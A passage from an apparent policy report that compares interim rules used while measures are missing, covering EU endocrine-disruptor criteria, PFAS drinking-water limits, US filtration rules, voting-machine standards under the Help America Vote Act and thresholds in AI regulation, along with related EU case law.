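The pesticide criteria took longer because Parliament vetoed a draft in October 2017 over an exemption. Greens/EFA's *European Parliament must stand by environmental restrictions* (2017) explains that the draft would have exempted certain disruptors from an existing ban meant to protect the environment. The Commission removed the exemption and adopted a new version in April 2018. The new criteria applied from 10 November that year.

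### The criteria and the guidance

Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/605* (2018), a pesticide substance is an endocrine disruptor if it meets three conditions:

1. It has an adverse effect on a whole organism or its offspring, such as impaired growth or reproduction.
2. It alters the function of the endocrine system.
3. The adverse effect is a consequence of that alteration.

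A substance can still avoid the human-health ban if evidence shows the effect is not relevant to people. Regulators must consider all relevant studies, including negative ones, and judge whether the link between the hormonal change and the harm is biologically plausible. They must disregard harm that is only a secondary result of general poisoning. The biocide criteria use the same three elements.

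The invented fungicide would now fail the second condition and avoid this ban. The insecticide would meet all three if someone had done the studies. Those studies matter because the new rules require evidence of harm, evidence of a hormonal effect and a plausible connection between them, while the old rules required only two existing classifications.

The criteria have no potency cut-off. The Commission based them on the WHO definition, which EFSA had endorsed before the deadline and which the Commission's regulation describes as having the widest consensus among scientists. The extra years produced more detail about how to weigh evidence. But the hardest disagreement was over whether to ban weak disruptors, and more research alone could not settle that.

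EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency published joint guidance in June 2018. It sets out how assessors should collect studies, separate evidence of harm from evidence of hormonal activity, and look for a plausible link between the two. It concentrates on oestrogens, androgens, thyroid hormones and the production of steroid hormones, for which tests are best developed. In December 2025, participants at a meeting described in EFSA's *Ad-hoc Meeting with Pesticides Industries Associations* were still raising concerns about the list of possible tests in an appendix to the guidance.

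### Slow identification and slower bans

A definition doesn't help much if nobody runs the tests needed to apply it. PAN Europe, a network that campaigns against pesticides, examined 33 approval decisions in 2019 and found that regulators had not requested relevant endocrine tests in 31 of them. Internationally agreed tests had been available since 2012. PAN Europe also said that in four cases EFSA had advised asking for tests and the Commission had refused to require them.

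The new criteria also added to an existing backlog. The EU began reviewing older biocides in 2000 and planned to finish by 2010, but has extended the programme three times, most recently to the end of 2030. In a December 2025 proposal, the European Commission listed the endocrine criteria among five main reasons for the delays, along with understaffed national authorities and poor applications. Companies submitted most of their applications between 2004 and 2008, long before they knew what evidence the criteria would require. Many then had to produce new studies, which are expensive because they often involve testing on vertebrates.

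Even clearly identifying a substance as an endocrine disruptor doesn't guarantee a quick ban. EFSA concluded in 2024 that fludioxonil, a fungicide, was an endocrine disruptor. In September 2026, campaigners were still asking the Dutch authority to withdraw products containing it, according to PAN Europe's *PAN Netherlands calls for the withdrawal of 50 endocrine disrupting pesticide products* (2026). Their request covered 50 products with substances that disrupt hormones or harm reproduction, and followed an EU Court of Justice ruling that national authorities must take the latest science into account.

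Later that month, member states voted to ban buprofezin, an insecticide. PAN Europe's *More delay in EU’s protection against hazardous pesticides* (2026) describes this as the only such ban after more than a year of standstill. PAN Europe is not a neutral observer, but the fludioxonil case supports its complaint that delays now occur after the scientific work is finished as well as before. In that case, regulators already had the criteria, the guidance and EFSA's conclusion, and only the Commission and national governments still had to decide.

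## Drinking water limits that wait for a test method

When the EU revised its drinking water law in 2020, it set a limit for a whole class of chemicals that laboratories couldn't measure accurately. The limit would not apply until the Commission had published guidelines on how to test for those chemicals. The bans on endocrine disruptors, by contrast, had relied on interim criteria until the Commission wrote proper ones.

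The chemicals are per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a group of around 10,000 synthetic compounds, according to the European Environment Agency. The chemist Thorsten Reemtsma explains in *Improved protection of drinking water against PFAS is good, but not enough* (2026) that manufacturers use them in products such as textiles and firefighting foam, and that some last more than a century in the environment.

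A laboratory normally measures a PFAS chemical by comparing the water with a pure reference sample, but many PFAS have no reference sample. They also differ so much in size and chemistry that a procedure that captures one may lose another.

### A limit with a condition attached

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/2184* (2020) sets two limits on PFAS in drinking water. "Sum of PFAS" allows 0.1 micrograms per litre for 20 named substances, which laboratories could already test for individually. "PFAS Total" allows 0.5 micrograms per litre for all PFAS together, but "shall only apply once technical guidelines for monitoring this parameter are developed". Once those guidelines exist, member states may use either limit or both.

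Neither limit is always stricter. Water with 0.09 micrograms of the named substances and 0.6 of other PFAS would meet the first limit and fail the second. Water with 0.15 micrograms of the named substances and 0.1 of others would fail the first and meet the second.

Article 13 gave the European Commission until 12 January 2024 to publish the guidelines, but it published them on 7 August 2024, almost seven months late. Under the transitional rules in Article 25, water suppliers did not have to monitor either quantity until 12 January 2026. The delay didn't change that date, because legislators had left two years between the two deadlines, but it gave laboratories less time to prepare.

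The legislators were more cautious about microplastics. They told the Commission to develop a way to measure them so that it could later add them to a watch list of substances to monitor. The Directive sets no limit for microplastics, not even a suspended one.

### Guidelines without an accurate method

The European Commission's *Technical guidelines regarding methods of analysis for monitoring* (2024) recommend a European standard, EN 17892, for the 20 named substances. Laboratories in several countries had tested the standard together. To check the limit properly, a laboratory should be able to measure as little as about 1.5 nanograms (billionths of a gram) of each substance per litre, and expert laboratories averaged 1.3 to 1.4.

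For PFAS Total, the Commission could recommend only three proxies:

- **Oxidation.** The laboratory uses a chemical reaction to turn many PFAS into a few acids that it can measure. Some PFAS don't turn into these acids, so the result may be much too low.
- **Combustion.** The laboratory extracts fluorine compounds from the water, burns them and measures the fluorine. This misses less, but it can include fluorine from substances that are not PFAS.
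- **Broad screening.** A sensitive instrument searches for many compounds without needing a reference sample for each. The amounts are approximate and depend partly on expert judgement.

The Commission acknowledged that none of the three methods can accurately quantify PFAS Total. None had a standard version, and there was too little data to ensure that they met the Directive's requirements for precision. Publishing the guidelines still satisfied the condition, because the Directive required only guidelines, not a working method. The trigger that the Commission later proposed for the high-risk AI rules was similarly vague about what counted as ready.

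In *Approaches and limitations of using extractable organofluorine*, Larsson, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried the combustion method on European tap water. They found it potentially useful for screening but reported that PFAS Total still had no standard method.

One difficulty is converting a fluorine measurement into a PFAS concentration. The Commission recommends multiplying by 1.45, which is correct for PFOA, a well-known PFAS. If a laboratory finds 300 nanograms of fluorine per litre, this gives 435 nanograms of PFAS, below the limit of 500. But trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), a very small PFAS, is only half fluorine by weight. If all the fluorine came from TFA, the water would contain 600 nanograms of TFA per litre and exceed the limit.

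Larsson and colleagues found between 92 and 720 nanograms of TFA per litre in Swedish tap water, so TFA alone could put some supplies over the limit. The combustion method also loses much of the TFA. In six Nordic samples, the extracts contained 36% to 89% less of it than the water did.

The Commission therefore advises laboratories to measure TFA separately and report the total with and without it. If subtracting TFA gives a negative number, the laboratory should mark the result as inconclusive. A negative number can occur even with perfect equipment. If water contained 400 nanograms of TFA and no other PFAS, the laboratory would find 200 nanograms of fluorine and convert this to 290 nanograms of PFAS. Subtracting the 400 nanograms of TFA would leave minus 110.

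The choice of figure could decide whether water is legal. A sample the researchers collected in Örebro, Sweden, in 2022 had 350 nanograms of fluorine per litre, or about 508 nanograms of PFAS by the Commission's formula, just over the limit. Without its 305 nanograms of TFA, the PFAS figure falls to about 203. The guidelines call for both figures but don't specify which one to compare with the limit.

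### What the total should include

Whether TFA belongs in the total depends on how PFAS are defined, so better chemistry would not settle it. The Directive names PFAS but doesn't define them. When the EU adopted the Directive, the only widely accepted definition was the OECD's, published in 2018. The OECD revised its definition in 2021, and the new version includes TFA.

National rules for TFA are far looser than the EU's limit for all PFAS. *Drinking Water Directive 2020/2184 (DWD)*, a web page from the fluorocarbon industry, lists a binding Danish limit of 9 micrograms per litre, an indicative Dutch value of 2.2 and German guidance of 60. Water with 5 micrograms of TFA per litre would meet Denmark's TFA limit but contain ten times the EU's PFAS Total limit if TFA counts towards it. The industry has an interest in how TFA is regulated because some refrigerants break down into it, but the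 figures come from national authorities.

Even a perfectly reliable test of PFAS Total could be a poor measure of danger, because the total adds up PFAS by weight, regardless of their potency. A Dutch public health institute estimates that TFA is 0.002 times as potent as PFOA, so 500 nanograms of TFA would be about as harmful as one nanogram of PFOA.

In March 2025, an EU scientific committee concluded that there was too little data to set a standard for total PFAS in rivers and groundwater. It recommended weighting each substance by its potency. The weight for TFA may change, because German authorities have proposed classifying it as harmful to reproduction and the World Health Organization is reviewing its health effects.

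### The position since January 2026

Both limits have been in effect since 12 January 2026, according to the European Commission, but each country can choose which to use. Germany chose the limit on the sum of 20 substances, according to White & Case's *New standards for drinking water in Germany*. From 2028, Germany will add a limit of 0.02 micrograms for four especially toxic ones. Ireland's health service, the HSE, also refers to the 20-substance limit in its guidance.

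This choice lets governments avoid setting a limit on something they can't measure well. But in a country that doesn't adopt the wider limit, a supplier could comply even if its water contained large amounts of PFAS outside the list of 20.

The EU's environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, said that member states now have "the rules and tools" to detect PFAS, according to Water News Europe's *European Member States start monitoring PFAS in drinking water*. That is fair for the 20 named substances but too optimistic for total PFAS. Still, Gilliver (2026) reported in *EU crackdown on ‘forever chemicals’ in drinking water not 'robust' enough* that the new rules brought the first systematic monitoring of PFAS across the EU. Reemtsma thinks the limits don't go far enough and governments should also restrict the use of PFAS more tightly.

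### A duty to treat the water

Under the U.S. *Safe Drinking Water Act*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a maximum level for a contaminant if measuring it is economically and technologically feasible. If it is not, the agency can require a "treatment technique" instead, which EPA's *Reviewing Treatment Methods for Six-Year Review of Drinking Water Standards* defines as an enforceable procedure or level of technological performance.

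The EU does something similar for acrylamide and epichlorohydrin, which can leak into water from certain plastics. Both are on the EPA's list of contaminants with a treatment technique. The EU sets a limit of 0.1 micrograms per litre for each, but officials calculate the amount from how much the plastic can release instead of testing the water.

Filtration is the best-known American example. In 1986, Congress gave the EPA 18 months to decide when suppliers that use rivers and lakes must filter their water. The agency took three years, and its 1989 rule required treatment that removed or killed 99.9% of *Giardia*, a parasite, and 99.99% of viruses.

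The rule did not specifically control *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that survives ordinary disinfection. In 1993, the parasite caused an outbreak in Milwaukee that made more than 400,000 people ill. Researchers linked the outbreak to at least 50 deaths among people with severely weakened immune systems.

EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (1998) explain why a maximum level would have been hard to enforce. Tests at the time could not show whether a parasite was alive, could infect people, or even belonged to a species that does. Very small numbers also mattered, because swallowing one live parasite carried an estimated 0.5% chance of infection.

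The agency instead required large suppliers to filter out at least 99% of *Cryptosporidium*. Most don't have to count parasites to prove it. They measure turbidity, or how cloudy the water is, after filtration. A plant with ordinary filters meets the requirement if it operates them properly and passes two tests:

- at least 95% of each month's readings are no higher than 0.3 turbidity units
- no reading is above 1 unit.

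Plants take these readings every four hours, so a plant that runs throughout a 30-day month takes 180. At least 171 must be at or below 0.3. The other nine can be higher, but a single reading of 1.1 breaks the rule.

Plants must also monitor each filter continuously. If a filter gives two readings above 1 unit, 15 minutes apart, the supplier must report them to the state. If this happens three months in a row, the supplier must investigate the filter. If both readings are above 2 units two months in a row, an outside inspection follows. The supplier can therefore find a failing filter before anyone falls ill.

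### Does clear water mean safe water?

Some critics argued that it was too early to rely on turbidity as a proxy, because nobody had established a numerical relationship between cloudiness and the removal of *Cryptosporidium*. The EPA pointed to eight filtration studies. Their results varied, but well-run filters consistently removed at least 99% of the parasites when turbidity was below 0.3.

The studies are good evidence for the rule as a whole but can't guarantee the result at a particular plant. The EPA accepted that a state might show a plant was removing less than 99% despite passing the turbidity tests. Unless the state investigated, a supplier could comply with the rule and still deliver unsafe water.

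Removing the same percentage of parasites can also leave different numbers behind. If a river contains 1,000 parasites in a given volume of water, removing 99% leaves ten. If a cleaner river contains ten, the same treatment leaves an average of 0.1. The EPA had considered requiring more treatment for dirtier sources, but its national survey of parasites started late, and the results weren't ready by Congress's deadline for the rule.

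The agency estimated that, despite these weaknesses, the rule would prevent 110,000 to 463,000 illnesses a year. It also expected better filtration to remove other microbes, including some that suppliers weren't testing for. A limit on one named contaminant gives less protection against these other microbes.

### Choosing between the two designs

The main advantage of the EU's suspended limit is that it was fair to suppliers, who didn't have to meet it before there was official guidance on how to measure it. Suppliers and laboratories also knew several years in advance what the EU wanted to control. But the suspended limit didn't protect people who drank the water in the meantime, and the 20-substance limit didn't protect them either until 2026. It would have been better to require a validated method with a stated margin of error before the limit applied. That might have delayed the limit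 further, but suppliers would have known how to interpret a result.

A treatment technique can reduce harm sooner. But suppliers must pay for equipment even where the risk is low, and officials mostly check whether the equipment works, not whether the water is safe. Regulators may also keep using the technique where they could measure the contaminant. In *American Water Works Ass'n v. EPA* (ELR, 1994), a federal appeals court allowed the EPA to require treatment for lead, although laboratories could measure lead at a reasonable cost. The court accepted that a single national limit would not suit every water system. The EU does set a limit for lead.

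American law partly guards against leaving an outdated technique in place. *The Public Health and Welfare* (U.S. Code, 2021) requires the EPA to review each drinking water rule at least every six years, and any revision must protect health at least as well as the old rule.

The EU could have used this approach for PFAS by requiring suppliers with contaminated sources to install suitable filters. But that rule would have helped only if the filters worked. Researchers could check this for *Cryptosporidium* by counting it before and after filtration in a few careful studies, even though routine tests at every plant were impractical. They had no accurate way to measure all PFAS together, though they could have tested how well filters removed the 20 named substances. The European Environment Agency also warns that several technical and economic problems prevent suppliers from widely using PFAS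 removal techniques.

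## Voting machines bought before the new standards were written

The EU did not apply its limit on total PFAS until officials had published testing guidelines. In 2002, by contrast, the US Congress offered states money for new voting machines and set deadlines for installing them, although nobody had yet written the new technical standards.

The 2000 presidential election depended on hand recounts of punch-card ballots in Florida. Voters marked these ballots by punching out small pieces of card. Many had not punched all the way through, so officials had to decide what those voters had meant. Congress responded with the *Help America Vote Act of 2002*, which became law on 29 October.

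### Money with a deadline

The Act authorised $325 million to replace punch-card and lever machines. A state could get up to $4,000 for each precinct that had used them in November 2000. It had to replace them all by the November 2004 election or, if it had a good reason for delay, by the first federal election after 1 January 2006. A state that missed its deadline had to repay a share of the money in proportion to the number of precincts that still had the old machines. If it had received $4 million for 1,000 precincts and 50 of them still had the old machines, it would owe $200,000.

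Another $325 million was for general improvements, and $3 billion over three years was mainly to help states meet the Act's new requirements. States could also use some of this money to reimburse themselves for suitable equipment bought since the 2000 election.

Section 301 set the requirements. From 1 January 2006, every voting system in a federal election had to:

- let voters check and correct their choices in private before casting a ballot
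- warn voters who chose too many candidates, although places with paper ballots could use voter education instead
- produce a permanent paper record for recounts
- give people with disabilities the same privacy and independence as other voters, with at least one suitable machine at each polling place
- offer other languages where the Voting Rights Act required them
- keep counting errors below a set rate.

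Only the error-rate requirement referred to a technical standard, which the Federal Election Commission had issued earlier in 2002. The list did not require machines to resist tampering or to show voters the paper record. A machine could therefore store votes in its memory and print them after the polls closed, and if the memory was wrong, the printout would be too.

### Guidelines that arrived 19 days early

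The Act created the four-member Election Assistance Commission to adopt guidelines for testing voting systems. The director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal government's measurement institute, would chair a 15-member committee to advise the commission. The guidelines would be voluntary, and states could get the money without following them.

The 2002 standards were the interim rule until the Commission replaced them. Fischer (2006), in *Federal Voluntary Voting System Guidelines*, explains that manufacturers treated them as mandatory because many states bought only systems that had passed federal tests.

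The purchasing deadlines and the work on the guidelines overlapped:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2003 | Deadline for appointing the commissioners |
| January 2004 | The Commission begins work |
| July 2004 | The technical committee begins work |
| November 2004 | First deadline for replacing old machines |
| 13 December 2005 | The Commission adopts the guidelines |
| 1 January 2006 | Section 301 applies |
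| December 2007 | The guidelines take effect |
| February 2009 | The Commission certifies the first system under them |

The late appointments explain only part of the problem. Even if the Commission had started on time and worked at the same pace, it would have adopted the guidelines in about February 2005, after the first replacement deadline. When it did adopt them, it gave manufacturers two years to adapt, and the first system to pass spent 17 months in evaluation, according to Route Fifty's *EAC certifies first voting system under voluntary guidelines testing program* (2009).

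States could not wait that long without breaking federal law. In September 2005, GAO's *Federal Efforts to Improve Security and Reliability of Electronic Voting Systems* warned that the Commission's work was unlikely to have much effect on the 2006 elections. Fischer also noted a concern that the new guidelines might make equipment states had just bought look inadequate. Congress kept its deadline, whereas EU legislators postponed the duties in their high-risk AI rules when the standards ran late.

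### What counties bought

Many counties chose direct-recording electronic machines, which store votes in a computer's memory. Voters usually make their choices on a touch screen or with buttons. By the 2006 election, 36% of counties, with 38.4% of registered voters, used these machines, according to the consultancy Election Data Services. Another 56%, with 48.9% of voters, used optical scanners, which count paper ballots that voters have marked.

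The Act encouraged the use of electronic machines. Section 301 named them as one way to meet the disability requirement, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Direct Recording Electronic Voting Machine (DRE) Controversy* described them as the only type that met it at the time. But the Act required only one accessible machine per polling place, so a county could have bought one electronic machine for each and scanners for most voters.

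The 2006 figures overstate how many voters lacked a paper record, because some electronic machines had printers that let voters check one. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, found that almost a quarter of Election Day voters in 2016 would still use machines without a paper backup.

### Certified machines with weak security

Experts found serious weaknesses in machines that had passed the older federal tests. GAO's 2005 review of other organisations' studies described systems that did not encrypt votes or activity logs, so someone could change both without detection. On some machines, an intruder could alter the ballot files so that a vote for one candidate counted for another. Other faults were simpler, such as weak passwords and easily picked locks.

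GAO cautioned that many findings concerned particular models or an election in a single jurisdiction, and that experts disagreed about how common the problems were. But some local faults had caused machines to lose or miscount votes in federal elections.

California commissioned a broader review in 2007, led by computer scientists from the University of California. Their security teams got past the physical and software protections of every system they tested, according to ABC News' *California Report Slams E-Voting System Security*. This showed that skilled attackers could break into the machines, but not that anyone had changed an election result. Without paper records, officials could not compare a suspicious total with ballots that voters had checked, which made the risk harder to accept.

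Fischer reports two criticisms of the older testing system: its standards did not cover security weaknesses that researchers later found, and laboratories tested machines in controlled conditions instead of realistic elections. The 2005 guidelines strengthened the security requirements but did not address the second criticism. They also set requirements for voter-checked paper records but did not make all electronic machines produce them, so a county that waited for the guidelines could still have bought a paperless machine.

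### Paying for a second replacement

On 3 August 2007, California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, withdrew approval from three voting systems and reapproved them with conditions, according to ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security*. Counties needed equipment for the 2008 primaries, which probably limited how strict Bowen could be. California was in a better position than some states because at least two-thirds of its voters had used paper ballots in November 2006, as Bowen told Government Technology.

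Florida replaced its machines sooner. It spent more than $30 million to get rid of punch cards, and six years later spent another $27.8 million on optical scanners for the 15 counties that had chosen touch screens. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a nonprofit, attributes the switch largely to a 2006 congressional race in Sarasota County, where more than 18,000 votes were missing from the count.

Nationally, the share of voters using electronic machines fell from 38% in 2006 to 32% in 2008, according to The Washington Times (2008). This was the first drop since Election Data Services began analysing the trend in 1980. But most places kept their machines much longer. Marketplace's *Voting precincts are steadily moving away from paperless machines* (2024) cites figures showing that 22% of registered voters lived in jurisdictions with direct-recording machines in 2016 and 9% in 2020.

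Most of these replacements depended on the age of the equipment and the money available. The Election Assistance Commission's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems* (2026) calculates that American jurisdictions have retired voting equipment after 9.7 years on average. After the first wave of purchases, officials generally bought little until 2014. Between 2018 and 2020, Congress authorised another $1.2 billion for elections, and jurisdictions retired many paperless machines. The Commission found it hard to separate the effects of the new money, the pandemic and the machines' age.

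No national total seems to exist for the cost of replacing the machines bought in the first wave. In Georgia alone, a 2019 contract for a new statewide system came to $107 million, including training, electronic voter lists and ten years of licence fees. The initial cost of the voting machines and scanners was $69 million.

Louisiana has used paperless voting machines statewide since 2006, according to Verified Voting's *Costs for Replacing Voting Equipment in 2024*. The state chose a replacement in 2018, but the governor cancelled the contract because officials had mishandled the bidding. Louisiana still used decades-old equipment in its May 2026 primary. NPR's *Replacing aging U.S. voting equipment will take years and billions of dollars* (2026) reports that technicians now take parts from broken machines to repair others.

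Buying voting machines locks in the standard they were built to meet. A better standard can formally replace it in a day, but the old one keeps its practical effect for as long as people use the machines.

### Version 2.0 and the machines still in use

The Commission's next update, version 1.1, came out in 2015, but no manufacturer submitted a system for certification under it. In February 2021, the Commission adopted version 2.0, which has stronger requirements for security, accessibility and ballot secrecy. It also requires paper records that officials can audit. NPR notes that paper records were already normal by then, so this requirement mostly confirmed what states had already done.

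The first laboratory received accreditation to test for version 2.0 in December 2022, and the first manufacturer applied two months later. A new system may have to meet about 1,200 requirements, which can take 6,000 to 8,000 separate tests. Manufacturers typically pay a laboratory about $1 million.

The Commission certified the first version 2.0 system, Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0, in July 2025, more than four years after adopting the standard. A Smartmatic system followed in November. These were still the only two certified systems in May 2026, though five manufacturers had other systems in testing or had applied.

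Meanwhile, the Commission continued to certify systems under older standards. Election Assistance Commission's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026) lists 88 systems and modified versions:

| Standard | Certified systems | Latest certification |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 standards | 5 | October 2012 |
| 2005 guidelines (version 1.0) | 81 | November 2025 |
| Version 2.0 | 2 | November 2025 |

The Election Assistance Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the commission has finished certifying systems under version 1.0. Existing certificates remain valid, so counties can keep using those systems.

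Probably close to 100% of voters with federally certified equipment use systems with older certifications, though no exact figure exists. The Commission describes the machines now in use as mostly certified to version 1.0 of the standards, and counties have only begun to adopt version 2.0 systems. Some states do not require federal certification.

The Commission's model, based on past replacement rates, predicts that jurisdictions will replace about 16% of current equipment by the 2028 presidential election and just over half by 2032. Some will buy version 1.0 systems again, since manufacturers still sell them and expect version 2.0 systems to cost 20% to 50% more. Replacing everything with version 2.0 equipment in 2028 would cost an estimated $2.71 billion. NPR reports that without much more federal money, the new standard might not be universal until the 2040s.

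State law can slow the change further. Some states have laws that name the 2005 guidelines or even the 2002 standards, and some of those requirements conflict with version 2.0. A state with such a conflict could be unable to approve a more secure machine until its legislature changes the law, much as the export limit of 2,000 MTOPS could remain in force after it stopped being useful because it was in a statute. A few other states require new systems to meet the latest version, which should speed up the change.

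### What the Commission could repair

The Commission could improve the test, accredit laboratories and stop certifying new systems under old rules. It could also withdraw a system's federal certification, but the Act gave it no power to make a county stop using a machine. Bowen had that power in California, and the governor and legislators in Florida had the money to buy replacements.

Sometimes adding equipment to old machines was cheaper than replacing them. Verified Voting describes a state that required printers on all its direct-recording machines by 2024. The printers give voters a paper record to check, though the machines' software may still be weak.

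None of this could recover the money already spent, and a county that had just bought machines had less left for better ones. Federal funding made the problem worse because it came in large, irregular payments. A county that turned down the first payment could not be sure of getting another when the standards were ready.

### The cost of keeping punch cards

Waiting would also have done harm, because the old equipment was failing. If Congress had made states wait for a system certified under the new guidelines, they would have used their existing machines in the 2004, 2006 and 2008 elections, and many blind voters would have had to keep telling someone else how they wanted to vote. Accessible machines were in use nationwide by the Act's fifth anniversary, according to a Pew Charitable Trusts review.

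Even with the deadlines, some 12 million registered voters in 2006 still lived in counties that used lever machines or punch cards. A law without deadlines would probably have left more voters with the old equipment.

The same problem has returned with version 2.0. Purchases have slowed since 2022, and the Commission suggests that some jurisdictions may have been waiting for the new systems. Its interviews with election officials do not suggest that this was widespread, but any county that did wait had to keep older machines running longer.

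Congress might have avoided much of the second round of spending by requiring a paper record that each voter could check. This would have worked a little like the American filtration rule for drinking water. Officials can use paper records to find and correct a wrong count, even though the records don't measure how secure a machine is. Optical scanners already used paper ballots, so most voters could have had this protection without a new security test.

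The machines that met the needs of voters with disabilities in 2002 were electronic, so providing for those voters without them would have been harder. Congress also had less warning of security problems than it may seem. The Congressional Research Service describes the security of electronic machines as a relatively minor issue until 2003, when several critical studies came out. By then, the Act was law and states could claim money for machines they had bought.

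## Uncertainty, lock-in and arbitrage across the cases

Legislators who lack a measure have to choose an interim rule that applies until one exists. Congress left voting machines under an older standard, and the other eight cases show five more approaches. The table groups all nine cases by interim rule.

| Case | What the law left blank | Who was to fill it | What applied meanwhile | What happened |
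|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | The test for high-impact capabilities | European Commission | Provisional number: 10²⁵ FLOP | No official test by early December 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | The technical conditions for reporting | Commerce Department | Provisional number: 10²⁶ operations for most models | President Trump revoked the order before a final rule |
| Computer export controls | Nothing at first, but the level needed updating | The president, after reporting to Congress | Provisional number: 2,000 MTOPS | A desktop computer passed the level within two years |
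| EU high-risk AI rules | How to measure accuracy, and how much is enough | CEN and CENELEC | Suspended duty | Standards ran late and legislators postponed the rules |
| PFAS Total in drinking water | The test method | European Commission | Suspended duty | Guidelines came out without an accurate method |
| Endocrine disruptors | The scientific criteria | European Commission | Borrowed criteria, from cancer and reproductive harm | A court ruled against the Commission; criteria applied from 2018 |
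| Voting machines | New technical guidelines | Election Assistance Commission | Older standard, from 2002 | Many counties bought machines they later had to replace |
| California and New York | Capability thresholds and tests | Each large developer | The developer's own threshold | Companies chose different wording and can revise it |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | The cyber threshold and its test | Director of the NSA | Official discretion | The government finished a framework and kept it secret |

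Two cases fit the grouping only loosely. Exporters could calculate a computer's rating from the start, so the 2,000 MTOPS level was provisional only in the sense that the president could change it. In California and New York, the law doesn't provide for an official threshold to replace the ones developers set, so the developers' thresholds are not a stopgap.

### Who carries the uncertainty

A provisional number gives companies the most certainty. A developer that plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP can tell at once that the EU's presumption won't apply. But very capable models below the number may still belong in the upper tier on a literal reading of the AI Act. This leaves their developers, and anyone the models might harm, uncertain.

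Suspending a duty spares companies from penalties under a rule they can't check their compliance with, but it leaves the public with the risk. It also doesn't settle what the rule will require. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the 2026 amendments to the AI Act were more cosmetic than real and mainly gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the high-risk rules demand too much. The Act's supporters would dispute that, but they could still accept the point about time.

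Borrowed criteria produce both false positives and false negatives. The EU's interim test for endocrine disruptors could ban a pesticide that had no effect on hormones and approve one that did, so the uncertainty affected both manufacturers and consumers. The older standard for voting machines protected sellers better than buyers. A county could buy a certified machine, follow every federal rule and still have to replace the machine a few years later.

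Developers who write their own thresholds can choose wording they know they can meet, so outsiders bear the uncertainty. Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act similarly lets a provider keep a system with one of the sensitive uses in Annex III out of the high-risk class by concluding that it poses no significant risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm but doesn't explain how to combine them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) warn in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that leaving the method to companies could lead to "risk hacking", in which they adjust what they measure to get a lower classification.

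Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a harm that its provider scores at 100 for severity, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing another that it scores at 1. Multiplying probability by severity gives 0.1 for both. Gasiola and colleagues think a method that considers severity first fits the Act better. Under that method, the rare, grave harm would count as more serious, so a provider free to choose between the two methods would have a reason to multiply.

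When officials have discretion, developers and their customers have to guess what they will decide, and foreign customers probably have the least information. In June 2026, AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that the first users of OpenAI's new model would all be American. Bertuzzi's *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did. European customers had no published standard they could have met to get either model sooner.

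### Legal limits in Europe

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets legislators delegate power to the Commission only over the "non-essential elements" of a law. Parliament and the Council must settle the essential ones themselves. The Court of Justice uses objective criteria to tell the two apart, and treats a choice as essential if it requires weighing conflicting political interests.

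If the Commission raised the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold to 10²⁶, a company could argue that the figure is essential because it largely decides who has the heavier duties. That argument would probably fail, because Article 51(3) expressly covers the thresholds, as does artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 173*, and the definition of high-impact capabilities guides the choice. The legislators also keep some control, since either Parliament or the Council can revoke the power at any time under Article 97, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, though delegated acts already in force remain valid.

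The challenge would be stronger if the Commission changed the kind of model the Act covers. Article 51(3) refers to thresholds in paragraph 1, but in the European Commission's consolidated text, paragraph 1 contains no number, only the condition that a model has high-impact capabilities. Replacing that condition with a fixed level of hacking skill might be good policy, but it looks like a choice for legislators.

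The EU's courts have already annulled rules because a test procedure did not reflect how a product is used. The Commission's energy label for vacuum cleaners relied on tests with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless machines, objected that this ignored how vacuum cleaners perform as they fill up. In 2017, the Court of Justice treated it as essential to the parent law that the label reflect energy consumption during use. The General Court annulled the label rules the next year. A benchmark that gave models a far smaller token budget than customers use could face a similar objection.

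The principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear and their effects foreseeable, especially when they impose costs or penalties. Courts accept general wording if a careful company with expert advice could work out what it means, so the capability condition in Article 51 would probably survive a direct challenge. A fine based on that condition would be much easier to contest. If the Commission fined the developer of a distilled model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for failing to notify, the developer could mount a strong defence by arguing that no official test existed and that the Commission's own guidelines did not require notification in its situation.

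Legal certainty would also prevent the EU from imposing duties through a secret threshold like the NSA's. In 2009, the Court of Justice decided the case of a passenger whom airport staff in Vienna had ordered off a plane for carrying tennis rackets. The list of prohibited items was in an unpublished annex to an EU regulation, and the Court held that the annex could not bind passengers.

Harmonised standards raise a different problem, because private bodies write them. *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016) concerned crushed rock that an Irish builder had bought and a European standard for such material. The CJEU held that it could interpret the standard because the standard formed part of EU law. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, expects this ruling to bring judges further into technical standardisation. The Court also held that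 the standard did not bind an Irish court in how it established whether the rock complied with the contract.

*Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* reads the judgment narrowly, as a ruling about which questions national courts may refer to the Court of Justice. A later case makes that reading harder to defend. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, including copyright. The Court annulled the refusal on 5 March 2024 (FRA, *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment*, 2024) because the standards' legal effects made them part of EU law, which created an overriding public interest in disclosure (IPPT, *Toy safety standards part of EU law*, 2024). LexisNexis' *Overriding public interest requires disclosure of EU harmonised standards*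 (2024) concludes that the reasoning extends to other standards that are mandatory or create a presumption of compliance.

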